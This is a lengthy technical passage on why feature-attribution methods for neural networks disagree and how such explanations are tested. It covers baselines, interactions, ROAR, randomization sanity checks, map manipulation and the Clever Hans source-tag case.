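For the neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for several defendants. Two pairs agreed well across all measures and models: the gradient with SmoothGrad, and input times gradient with Integrated Gradients. Agreement was consistently weaker between a method from the first pair and one from the second. This fits the distinction between sensitivity, which the first pair measures as slopes, and relevance, which the second measures as contributions.

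Explanation methods disagreed at least as much on the neural networks as on logistic regression, a linear classifier. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so methods make different mistakes. This may be part of the reason, but methods can also disagree without making mistakes, as the gradient and input times gradient do for the linear model x₁ − x₂.

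Agreement was lower for text. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement on the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average sentence, was below 0.1. This is poor, although random rankings would average only about 0.02. The highest feature agreement reported was 0.61, between the gradient and input times gradient. LIME's rank correlation with the other methods averaged 0.273, compared with 0.113 for KernelSHAP.

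On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which rated whole segments of each image, had a rank correlation of 0.90 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which rated individual pixels, had a rank correlation of only 0.001. Krishna and colleagues conclude that agreement may depend strongly on the size of the features. But the two comparisons also involve different methods. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the effects of hiding segments, while Integrated Gradients measures contributions and SmoothGrad measures slopes. Testing the effect of feature size would require comparing the same two methods on both pixels and segments.

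### How practitioners choose between explanations

In the interviews, 22 of the 25 data scientists said they almost always used several methods for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. To find out how people deal with this, Krishna and colleagues surveyed 25 people, 12 of whom had been interviewed. Of the 25, 13 worked at universities and 12 in industry.

Krishna and colleagues showed each participant five pairs of explanations for predictions by the COMPAS network. They had chosen pairs that disagreed strongly by their measures, and in 68% of the answers participants said the explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When asked which explanation they would rely on, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and input times gradient 7.0% of the time.

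Their reasons had little to do with the network. In 33% of cases they considered one method better in general, for instance because it had a stronger theory or was more recent. In 32%, one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23% they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Choosing by intuition is risky when the explanation is meant to find mistakes. If a network relies on an irrelevant feature, its explanation should look wrong, and someone choosing by intuition would discard it.

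Fourteen participants said that they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, such as picking their favourite method. Five had no way to resolve the disagreements, and one of these wrote that there was "no clear answer to me". The other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of respondents use ad hoc rules or are unsure, therefore describes 12 people. The result is still worrying, because the researchers recruited from groups that specialise in explanations.

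### Different questions and different neighbourhoods

Knowing why two methods disagree could help practitioners choose between them. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) offers an explanation that covers all six methods above. As Krishna and colleagues summarise it, each method approximates the model by a linear function near the input, but the methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure the approximation error.

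For example, the saturated function from earlier, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2, we can choose the slope that best matches the function's slopes over some neighbourhood. If we measure error by the squared difference, the best choice is the average slope.

| Neighbourhood | Best slope | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Points extremely close to 2 | 0 | Gradient |
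| Normally distributed noise around 2, standard deviation 1 | 0.16 | SmoothGrad |
| The line from 0 to 2 | 0.5 | Integrated Gradients |

Each slope is correct only for its own neighbourhood. A slope of 0 correctly predicts that the output stays the same when x moves from 2 to 1.9, but misses the change when x drops to 0. A slope of 0.5 gives the correct total change from 2 to 0, but wrongly predicts a change between 2 and 1.9. Han and colleagues prove more generally that no method can be the best approximation over every neighbourhood. They advise users to pick the method that best approximates the model in the neighbourhood that matters to them.

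This advice is useful for studying how the model behaves, but it doesn't help with methods that aren't meant to approximate the model. For the model x₁ − x₂, PatternNet returns (1, 0). If these values were read as slopes, the one for x₂ would be wrong in every neighbourhood. But PatternNet differs from the gradient because it has a different purpose, so measuring its approximation error would only penalise it for not doing something it isn't meant to do.

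### Different baselines and encodings

One of the interviewed data scientists described two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which bankruptcy contributed positively to the refusal and one in which it contributed negatively, and felt able to trust the prediction only with the first. Both explanations could be correct. Suppose each past bankruptcy adds 1 to the score for refusal, and the applicant has one. The bankruptcy then contributes 1 compared with an applicant who has none, and −1 compared with an applicant who has two.

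Such reversals also occur in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which changing the Integrated Gradients baseline from zero to the average input reversed the sign of most features' attributions for the same model and prediction.

*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) studies why explanation methods disagree, using simulated data in which the true effect of each feature is known. It groups methods by what they measure and shows that changing the baseline changes the attributions even when the features' effects stay the same. It also examines how feature scaling and encoding affect explanations.

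The encoding of a feature can change its relevance even when the model's scores stay the same. Suppose a model adds 2 to a patient's risk score if the patient smokes. If smoking is coded as 1 and not smoking as 0, the weight is 2, and input times gradient gives a relevance of 2 for a smoker and 0 for a non-smoker. If the codes are 1 and −1 instead, a weight of 1 and a constant offset of 1 produce the same scores, but the relevances are 1 and −1. For a smoker, a feature with a relevance of 1.5 would rank below smoking with the first encoding and above it with the second.

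The results differ because input times gradient implicitly compares every feature with zero, and zero means something different in each encoding. If half the patients smoke, Integrated Gradients with the dataset average as its baseline gives 1 and −1 under both encodings.

### Interactions and correlated features

Explanations can also differ because features interact. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to measure a feature's effect on a single prediction. The pure effect is the change in the score when the feature is added with all others absent. The full effect is the change when it is added after all the others, which occlusion measures. Shapley values lie between these because they average the change over all orders in which the features can be added.

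The methods disagree completely on the maximum and minimum functions. The table gives the effect of either feature at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of zero. The interaction is the change in the score minus both pure effects.

| Score | Pure effect | Shapley value | Full effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(x₁, x₂) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The pure effect leaves the interaction out, the Shapley value includes half of it, and the full effect includes all of it. Herbinger and colleagues prove a general result: if two methods treat absent features the same way, the difference between their values for a feature is a weighted sum of the interactions involving that feature, so the methods agree when there are no interactions.

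Correlated features are the other main source of disagreement in their account. Their example is the model

3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄,

where x₃ is either 1 or −1 with equal probability and x₄ varies normally around x₃. For an input with x₄ = 1, the pure effect of x₄ is 2 if the method fills in the other features independently. If the method fills them in with values that fit x₄ = 1, the effect is 2.76. A value of 1 for x₄ makes it likely that x₃ is also 1, which raises the expected value of x₃ from 0 to 0.76. Herbinger and colleagues prove that when two methods differ only in this choice, their disagreement comes entirely from the difference between the two ways of filling in features.

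GRANITE uses these results to reduce disagreement without changing the model. It splits the data step by step, as a decision tree does, into regions where two chosen methods differ as little as possible. In the example, x₂ averages zero, so the pure effect of x₁ over the whole dataset is 0, while its full effect is 3x₁x₂. Where x₂ = 1, the product becomes 3x₁, which depends only on x₁, so both measures return it.

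The regional explanations agree because each compares the input only with the average in its region. In the region where x₃ = 1, both ways of filling in features give x₄ = 1 an effect of 0, because the average of x₄ there is already 1. The earlier values were 2 and 2.76, so the split does not show that either was right. x₂ has no effect within the region where x₂ = 1, because it no longer varies there. Readers can learn that x₂ decides the direction of x₁'s effect only by comparing the regions. The agreement is useful if readers see the region's boundaries along with the map, but could mislead them otherwise.

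These theorems don't cover every choice either. With a linear model and independent features, there are no interactions or correlations, but the relevances can still differ depending on whether the baseline is zero or the dataset average.

### Approximation error

Some disagreement is numerical error, for instance when Integrated Gradients averages slopes at too few points. Sarpong and Commey discuss the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply and then flattens. With a baseline of 0, the exact relevance at x = 1 is 0.993, but the slope there is only 0.034. If we divide the line from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and average the slopes at their midpoints, two intervals give a relevance of 0.78, five give 0.95 and ten give 0.98.

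Completeness helps detect this error, because the relevances should add up to 0.993 and any shortfall means the calculation used too few points. For LIME and KernelSHAP, which sample feature combinations at random, one can repeat the calculation with more samples and see whether the values change.

Approximation error probably explains little of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found, because they either increased the number of samples until the explanations barely changed or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended. People who run the same methods with few samples to save time may see more disagreement than the study found.

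### Different models with the same predictions

All the causes so far apply to a single model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) instead kept the explanation method the same and changed the model. The study used 24 datasets and compared logistic regression with four classifiers that combine many decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and random forests). Their average accuracies were similar, ranging from 79.2% for logistic regression to 82.7% for XGBoost.

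Thackshanaramana compared five classifiers' Shapley values on the test inputs that all five gave the same label, on average 68.3% of the total. Of the 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% had a rank correlation below 0.5. The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and logistic regression.

The two models' lists of their top three features, which people would look at first, differed in at least one place in 76.8% of the comparisons. For COMPAS defendants whom both models rated as high-risk, the most important feature was the number of prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression. Each explanation may still describe its own model correctly.

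A further comparison included neural networks. The table shows the average rank correlation and the share of comparisons below 0.5.

| Models compared | Average correlation | Below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |

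Thackshanaramana concludes that the type of model causes the disagreement. The paper also proves that if the true relationship contains an interaction, the gap between explanations of tree-based and linear models persists with more data, because trees can represent interactions and linear models can't. However, the explanations of two neural networks disagreed almost as often as those of a linear model and a tree-based one, so the type of model is not the only cause.

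The paper's main evidence is also weaker than it looks. Shapley values from two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1, compared with 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression. But XGBoost makes no random choices with its default settings, so the two runs probably produced the same model. The Shapley values were also exact for the tree-based models but estimated from 1,000 samples for logistic regression. The check for random variation covered only the exact values, so sampling error may account for a small part of the gap.

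The models also agreed only on the label. One might assign it a probability of 51% and another 99%, so their scores can differ. Even identical scores on all the data wouldn't guarantee identical explanations. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every input. The models x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then always give the same score. With a baseline of zero, their relevances at (1, 1) are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and each accurately describes how its model computes the score.

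In this example, the explanations differ because the models differ, so the disagreement is a reason to trust the method. Shapley values that follow the correlations in the data would be (0.5, 0.5) for all three models, which would hide that one model ignores x₁ and another ignores x₂.

Thackshanaramana proposes a reliability score, the average rank correlation between the explanations of several models that give an input the same label. The explanations of four models agreed with that of a fifth 89.2% of the time when the four models' score was above 0.7, but only 34.1% of the time when it was below 0.5. The score helps a bank estimate whether choosing another model would have changed the reasons it gives an applicant.

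### An impossibility theorem

A theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, limits what a user can infer about a model from one kind of relevance map, and would hold even if all maps of that kind agreed. Some researchers nevertheless use it to explain why methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, take it to mean that no method can have all of a small set of reasonable properties, and that disagreement is therefore unavoidable.

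It applies to methods that are complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients and Shapley values. With many baselines, completeness refers to their average score. Linearity requires that, when a model adds up separate functions of single features, each feature receives the relevance its function would have by itself.

Suppose a user wants to know whether a model behaves in a certain way near the input, for example whether raising a feature slightly would raise the score. The user applies some test to the relevances and answers yes or no. The sensitivity of the test is the probability of a correct yes, and its specificity is the probability of a correct no, each for the model on which the test does worst. The theorem states that if the class of possible models is rich enough, every such test satisfies

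sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Ignoring the relevances and tossing a coin would give a total of exactly 1, so in the worst case the relevances are no better than guessing.

Two models with one feature show how this happens. Let f(x) = x, and let g(x) equal 1.5x up to x = 0.8 and 2 − x after that. Both models score 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness forces a relevance of 1 in both cases. Yet raising x slightly above 1 raises the score of f and lowers that of g. A test that uses only the relevance to decide whether raising x raises the score must treat the two models alike. If it answers yes with probability p, it is right about f with probability p and about g with probability 1 − p, which add up to 1.

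The result depends on the model class being rich. If the user knows that the model is linear, dividing a feature's relevance by the change in that feature gives the exact slope. Neural networks, however, are generally flexible enough to change slope near the input and compensate elsewhere, as g does. The result also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show how often relevances mislead people about the networks they use.

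It doesn't cover the gradient either, because the gradient isn't complete. In the example, the gradient is 1 for f and −1 for g, so the user can answer their question directly from it. They can also answer it by running the model again with a slightly larger x. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this sort of direct evaluation once the user has decided what to find out.

### A protocol for disagreements

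A user who sees two conflicting maps can check for most of the causes above before blaming either method. Sarpong and Commey propose four steps:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output, such as the score and not the probability, and use the same features, such as pixels or segments.
2. Compare the methods' baselines and how they treat absent features.
3. Measure each method's approximation error by repeating the calculation with more samples or steps.
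4. Call the disagreement substantive only if the first three steps find no difference that could explain it.

Most of the comparisons by Krishna and colleagues stop at the second step. A gradient map and a KernelSHAP map measure different quantities, so they can differ without either being wrong. But a method that ranks the features differently each time it runs with the same settings is unstable.

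The protocol's list for the second step is too short. The maps (2, 0) and (0.67, 1.33) explain the same score with the same features and no sampling error, and differ only in their propagation rule. Occlusion and Shapley values can use the same baseline and treat absent features the same way, yet return 0 and 0.5 respectively for max(x₁, x₂). Under the protocol, this would count as a substantive disagreement, although the interaction between the two features fully explains it.

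Sarpong and Commey go too far in the other direction by basing the protocol on the principle that, when methods make different choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. Occlusion and Shapley values with the same baseline would agree for a model without interactions, so the gap between 0 and 0.5 does contain information about the model. The functions f and g are another example, since their relevances are equal but their gradients have opposite signs. A user who knows exactly how two methods differ can learn something from the difference between their maps that neither map shows by itself.

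## Whether an agreed explanation is a correct one

Two methods can return the same map and both be wrong. Whether their agreement is evidence that the map is correct depends on whether they make mistakes independently. Suppose an input has ten features, and two methods each identify the most important one correctly 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other nine features, both methods pick the correct feature in 36% of cases and the same wrong one in less than 2%. A shared answer is then correct about 95% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they agree on every input, but the shared answer is correct only 60% of the time.

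We can't assume the methods are independent, because many use the same gradients and several multiply them by the same input. To find out whether methods share mistakes, researchers need tests that evaluate a map without comparing it with other maps.

### Removing regions in order of relevance

Samek and colleagues' experiment, which replaced squares of photographs, was a test of this kind and covered DeconvNet and LRP as well as sensitivity. It used 5,040 photographs from each of three datasets: SUN397 and MIT Places, which show scenes, and ILSVRC2012, which shows objects. One network, trained on MIT Places, classified both sets of scenes, and another classified the objects.

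Each map ranked the squares of a photograph, which measured 9 by 9 pixels. Samek and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked square with random pixels, recorded the new score, and continued down the ranking until they had replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of the image. They then calculated the average drop,

AOPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σₖ (f(x) − f(xₖ)),

where xₖ is the image after k replacements, k runs from 0 to L, and AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve". The final figure is the mean over all photographs.

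Suppose a classifier gives an image made of three squares a score of 10. If perturbing the squares in the order one map ranks them lowers the score to 4, 3 and 2, the drops are 0, 6, 7 and 8, and the AOPC is their average, 5.25. If another map's order lowers the score to 9, 8 and 2, the AOPC is only 2.75, because that map ranked the most important square last.

LRP had the highest AOPC on all three datasets. DeconvNet came second, clearly ahead of random order, and sensitivity came last. All five researchers had helped to develop LRP, but they argue that the test doesn't favour it, since the test doesn't use completeness. They also concede that sensitivity addresses a slightly different problem, since the test makes large changes.

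DeconvNet came second, although Nie and colleagues found that its maps hardly depend on the class. If a photograph shows a single object, any map that marks the object will rank important squares first, even if it contains no information about why the network chose one class over another.

### Removing and retraining

A photograph with patches of random pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the image is unusual rather than because it lacks important information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed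 for classification was still there.

Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), includes this retraining:

1. Compute a map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the pixels that each map ranks highest, from 10% to 90% of them, with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the maps.

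Hooker and colleagues applied the test to ImageNet and to collections of bird and food photographs. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation all did worse than a random ranking at every level of removal, and no better than a Sobel edge detector. Ordinary SmoothGrad did not help, but two variants did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the slopes before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

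Retraining removes the problem of unfamiliar images, but it also changes what the test measures, as the two-feature example shows. The table gives the accuracy on the four-input dataset when we replace one feature with its average of 0.5. With both features intact, the classifier x₁ − x₂ gets all four inputs right.

| Replaced feature | Original classifier | Retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 50% | 50% |
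| x₂ | 50% | 75% |

The original classifier needs both features equally. A retrained one can still get three inputs right from x₁ alone, so ROAR ranks x₁ as more important. That ranking is reasonable for the data but doesn't describe the classifier that made the prediction. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same point about ROAR in general, describing it as more of an indicator of whether a method finds a dataset's key features.

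The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to justify retraining raise the same issue. Four of 16 features carried the class, and all 16 shared a common noise. Removing features in the order of a ranking that put the 12 uninformative ones first still lowered accuracy quickly when the model was not retrained. Hooker and colleagues count this as a failure of the simpler test. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone. But a linear model fitted to such data normally gives the 12 features some weight to cancel the common noise, so they are suppressors. Removing them damages the original model because it relies on them, so the ranking is not entirely wrong about the model even though it is wrong about the data.

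Redundant features cause another problem, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and a classifier uses only x₁, the correct map marks x₁. But if x₁ is removed, a retrained classifier can use x₂ instead with no loss of accuracy, which makes the correct map look useless.

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* notes that a retrained network can also learn from the positions of the removed pixels. If a map traces the outline of a bird, the grey pixels that replace the outline still have the shape of a bird, which can reveal the class. This could be one reason some maps did worse than random order.

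ROAR also seems to favour blurry maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) proposes a method whose maps scored slightly below those of Grad-CAM on small photographs. Smoothing the maps closed the gap. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised for a 2026 workshop) reports that this bias is persistent in both ROAR and a related test called ROAD, and lists papers up to 2025 that still rely on ROAR. The success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad may therefore be partly due to the shape of their maps, which tend to cover whole objects.

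### Randomizing the network

Another approach is to check whether a map depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the map with the original after each step. The second trains a new network on the same images with shuffled labels. This network can memorise its training images but learns no real connection between images and classes. A map that barely changes in either test can't help find mistakes in what the network learned.

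The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the tests, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, producing much the same maps no matter how many layers of an image network were randomized.

The results for input times gradient and Integrated Gradients depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the values when they compared the maps. With the signs kept, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero as soon as they randomized the top layers. When they used absolute values, the maps stayed similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible after they had randomized several blocks of layers.

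Input times gradient can rank the inputs in the same order of absolute value even after random weights replace the trained ones. For the input (3, 2), the trained weights (1, −1) give (3, −2), and the random weights (−0.8, 0.9) give (−2.4, 1.8). Both signs change, but x₁ still has the larger absolute value because it is larger in the input. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying an image by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The image's structure dominated both products, especially for handwritten digits, where the black background is zero and stays zero whatever the gradient is.

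Two methods that multiply by the input will return similar absolute maps even if their slopes are unrelated, so this agreement is not evidence that the explanation is correct. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients both multiply by the input, and they were one of the two pairs that agreed best in the comparison by Krishna and colleagues.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that several maps look like the output of an edge detector, and they explained why for a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. The slope for each pixel depends only on which of the nine neurons around it are active. In a uniform area the same neurons are active everywhere, so all the pixels get the same slope. At an edge the pattern of active neurons changes, so the edge shows up in the map even though the network has learned nothing about it. A viewer who expects an object's outline to matter could easily mistake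 such a map for an explanation.

### Backward passes that ignore the later layers

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) found that many more methods fail the weight test, and proved why some of them must. The proof concerns the positive-only rule, which LRP with α = 1 and β = 0, deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation all use in the hidden layers of ReLU networks. The rule passes relevance down in shares that are never negative. Each layer therefore mixes the relevance of its neurons, and after enough layers the result no longer depends on the starting point.

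Suppose every layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron in the layer below and 30% to the second. The second passes 40% and 60% to the same two neurons. We start with all the relevance on the first neuron to explain class A, and with all of it on the second to explain class B.

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
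| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |

Each layer reduces the difference between the two explanations to 30% of what it was. After ten layers, they would be the same to five decimal places. Negative shares can prevent this. If the first neuron passes on shares of 1.5 and −0.5, and the second passes on −0.5 and 1.5, the difference doubles at every layer. The explanations for the two classes then stay different, but small differences that don't matter are magnified too. Sixt and colleagues likewise found that LRP stopped converging when α and β were large enough, but that its maps became noisy.

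In a real network, the shares differ from layer to layer. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices, one for each layer, still approaches a matrix that turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same map. The proof assumes an infinite sequence of layers whose matrices converge, and it excludes some special cases. How close the product comes to such a matrix in a finite network has to be tested by experiment.

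The experiments used VGG-16, ResNet-50 and 200 photographs. They started the backward pass from two random vectors and measured the angle between the results. For every modified backward pass except DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which equals input times gradient, the two results converged until they were almost parallel, although LRP with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16. The experiments also compared each photograph's map for the correct class with its map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The index was very close to 1 for the methods that converged and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

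DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network. It keeps positive and negative contributions separate but lets each influence the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that influence, DeepLIFT converged like the failing methods. This is good evidence that the lack of such influence causes the convergence and is not just a property those methods happen to share.

The result also affects the methods that estimate the signal. PatternNet converged quickly, which may be acceptable for a method meant to recover the signal's direction. PatternAttribution converged more slowly, and Sixt and colleagues, who tested only one set of patterns, could not prove that it must converge. Still, PatternAttribution had outperformed every competitor when Kindermans and colleagues replaced image patches in order of relevance. Evidently, a removal test on photographs of single objects can't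 detect that a method gives nearly the same map for every class.

Using different rules in different layers, as Samek and colleagues recommend, only partly helps. With the basic rule in VGG-16's fully connected layers and the αβ rule below them, the map changed when the top layers had random weights. But the change mostly made whole areas stronger or weaker and left the fine detail unchanged. In ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, even this combination of rules converged.

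If several converging methods highlight the same feather, their agreement may be no evidence about the class. Deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation are hardly independent when both apply the same rule.

### Objections to randomization tests

Several researchers have since questioned what randomization tests measure. Some of the original results came from a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' version of Guided Backpropagation, which Sixt and colleagues confirmed. The bug kept the maps unchanged even when early layers had random weights. In Sixt and colleagues' corrected experiments, randomizing only the last layer still left the maps identical, so the main finding stands.

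Binder, Weber and colleagues found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) that randomization and removal tests rank explanation methods very differently. They ran both tests on three image networks, replacing regions with blurred copies in the removal test to keep the images more natural. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, input times gradient and Integrated Gradients in the removal test, but Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three in the randomization test.

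They trace the difference partly to noise. For two map patches A and B, the similarity index contains the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C₂ is a small constant. If both patches are independent noise, the covariance is zero and the factor is close to zero. In a randomization test, low similarity counts as a good result. A program that ignored both the image and the network and returned new random numbers each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps are noisy, which gives them an advantage that has nothing to do with being right.

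Binder and colleagues also argue that a correct map should stay partly the same after randomization. If the lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the score depend on it, so those pixels should have no relevance before or after randomization. In residual networks, connections that skip a layer carry most of its input past the random weights, so the class scores change little and the map should also change little.

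The same parts of the image will also often dominate the map whatever the weights in the layers above, because strong activations tend to outweigh weak ones. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into another neuron through random weights, and the activations in one group are five times as strong as in the other. When the strong group's contribution is positive, the weak group's contribution exceeds it only about 6% of the time.

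Binder and colleagues conclude that randomization can show whether a map depends on the weights, but not which of two methods that pass the test is better. Five of the six researchers had helped to develop LRP, which does poorly in these tests, but their argument about noise holds regardless. It is less convincing against Sixt and colleagues' comparison of classes, in which the network kept its trained weights and only the class changed, so there was no good reason for the maps for two unrelated classes to be almost identical.

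The choice of images matters too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained and an untrained network may both respond to it, and then a correct method would return similar maps for both. They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both for an untrained network but only the espresso for a network trained on the task, so it passes this test as easily as the gradient does.

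Yona and Greenfeld's finding doesn't contradict the proof that Guided Backpropagation loses information about the later layers. Training for the new task can change the early layers, which Guided Backpropagation depends on. The method may show that a network has learned to ignore baboons in general without showing why it labelled one image "espresso" rather than "banana". Their evidence also consists mainly of example images.

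*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) suggests that maps from modified backward passes represent the input information that the network used in its decision, not a score for each pixel. This would bring them closer to reconstruction than to relevance. Sarpong and Commey go further and explain each failure of an attribution method as the result of using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for. That explanation is fair for sensitivity maps in a removal test, but it doesn't fit the positive-only rule, whose designers intended it to explain the score of a chosen class.

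### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid removing pixels or randomizing weights if they create the data themselves and know in advance which features are informative. Wilming and colleagues generated images by the formula

x = λ₁ a y + λ₂ d ρ + λ₃ η.

The class y is −1 or 1, and a is the pattern it adds to the image. The distractor d appears with a random strength ρ that is independent of the class, and η is further noise. The three factors λ set the strength of each part. The correct answer is the set of pixels where a is not zero. Pixels that contain only the distractor and noise can act as suppressors.

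They trained linear classifiers on these images and measured how well each map separated the informative pixels from the rest. The methods included LIME, SHAP, LRP, deep Taylor decomposition, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. Most of them couldn't distinguish informative pixels from suppressors. The complexity of deep networks can't explain this failure, since the classifiers were linear.

The test counts credit for a suppressor as a mistake, which assumes that one side of the dispute over suppressors is right. It also favours methods based on the pattern formula, because with enough data that formula recovers a, up to a constant factor. The result is strong evidence against reading most maps as descriptions of the classes, but weak evidence about whether they describe the classifier.

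*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extended the test to one linear and three nonlinear tasks, using the Tetris images on which Gjølbye and colleagues later tested PatternLocal. Popular methods often did not significantly outperform random maps or edge detectors, and they marked pixels that had no statistical link to the class. If a map does no better than an edge detector, there is no evidence that it contains information about the classifier.

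Knowing which features distinguish the classes in a dataset doesn't fully establish which ones a classifier uses. A network might tell two shapes apart by a single corner. A faithful map would then mark only that corner, and a score based on the whole shape could penalise the map for leaving out the rest. The problem is smaller in Yona and Greenfeld's espresso task, because a network has to use the correct half of the image to do well.

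### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Even a map that passes these tests may not be stable. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, searched for a small change to a photograph that would turn its map h into a target map of their choice. They minimised

‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²,

where x′ is the altered photograph, g is the network's output and γ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. The photograph looked unchanged, and so did the prediction, but the map closely resembled the target, which could be the map of an entirely different picture. The attack worked on gradient maps, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, LRP and PatternAttribution.

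Dombrowski and colleagues blame the curvature of the network's function. For example, the function

f(x) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000 x₂)

barely depends on x₂, which can change the score by at most 0.01 in either direction. But at x₂ = 0 its gradient is (1, 10), so x₂ appears ten times as important as x₁. Increasing x₂ by 0.0016 reduces its slope to about zero. Increasing it by 0.0031 changes the slope to −10 and leaves the score where it was. To reduce this effect in networks, they replaced the ReLU with a smooth curve when computing the maps, which made the maps harder to manipulate.

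Each of these three gradients gives the correct slope at its own point. But someone who reads the map as a description of the photograph expects it to hold for a nearly identical photograph too.

Using several methods gives some protection, since Rieger and Hansen found that an average of three methods was harder to manipulate than the single methods. But a dishonest developer can manipulate the classifier instead of the image. Slack and colleagues, cited by Sixt and colleagues, built a biased classifier that hides its bias from both LIME and SHAP. Both methods run the classifier on artificially altered inputs. If the classifier can detect these inputs, it can behave fairly on them while discriminating against real applicants, and the two methods' explanations will agree but miss the bias.

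### The source tag in the horse photographs

Despite these problems, a map can lead to a real discovery. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used LRP to examine a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. For many pictures of horses, the relevance was concentrated on a source tag in the corner, a line of text naming the photographer's website. About a fifth of the horse pictures had one. The researchers named classifiers that give correct answers for the wrong reason after Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the questioner's body language.

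The map suggested that the classifier recognised horses partly by the tag, and Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing photographs. Removing the tag from a picture of a horse stopped the classifier from labelling it "horse", and adding the tag to a picture of a car made the classifier label the car "horse". High accuracy on the test images had hidden the problem, because those images came from the same collection and contained the same tags.

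The edits show that the classifier's output depends on the tag. The tag is a shortcut and not a suppressor because it was common in pictures of horses and so predicted the class. Together, the edits and this fact about the data support the explanation without assuming that LRP is reliable. A second attribution method that also highlighted the tag would have been much weaker evidence, because it might have been responding to the sharp edges of the text.

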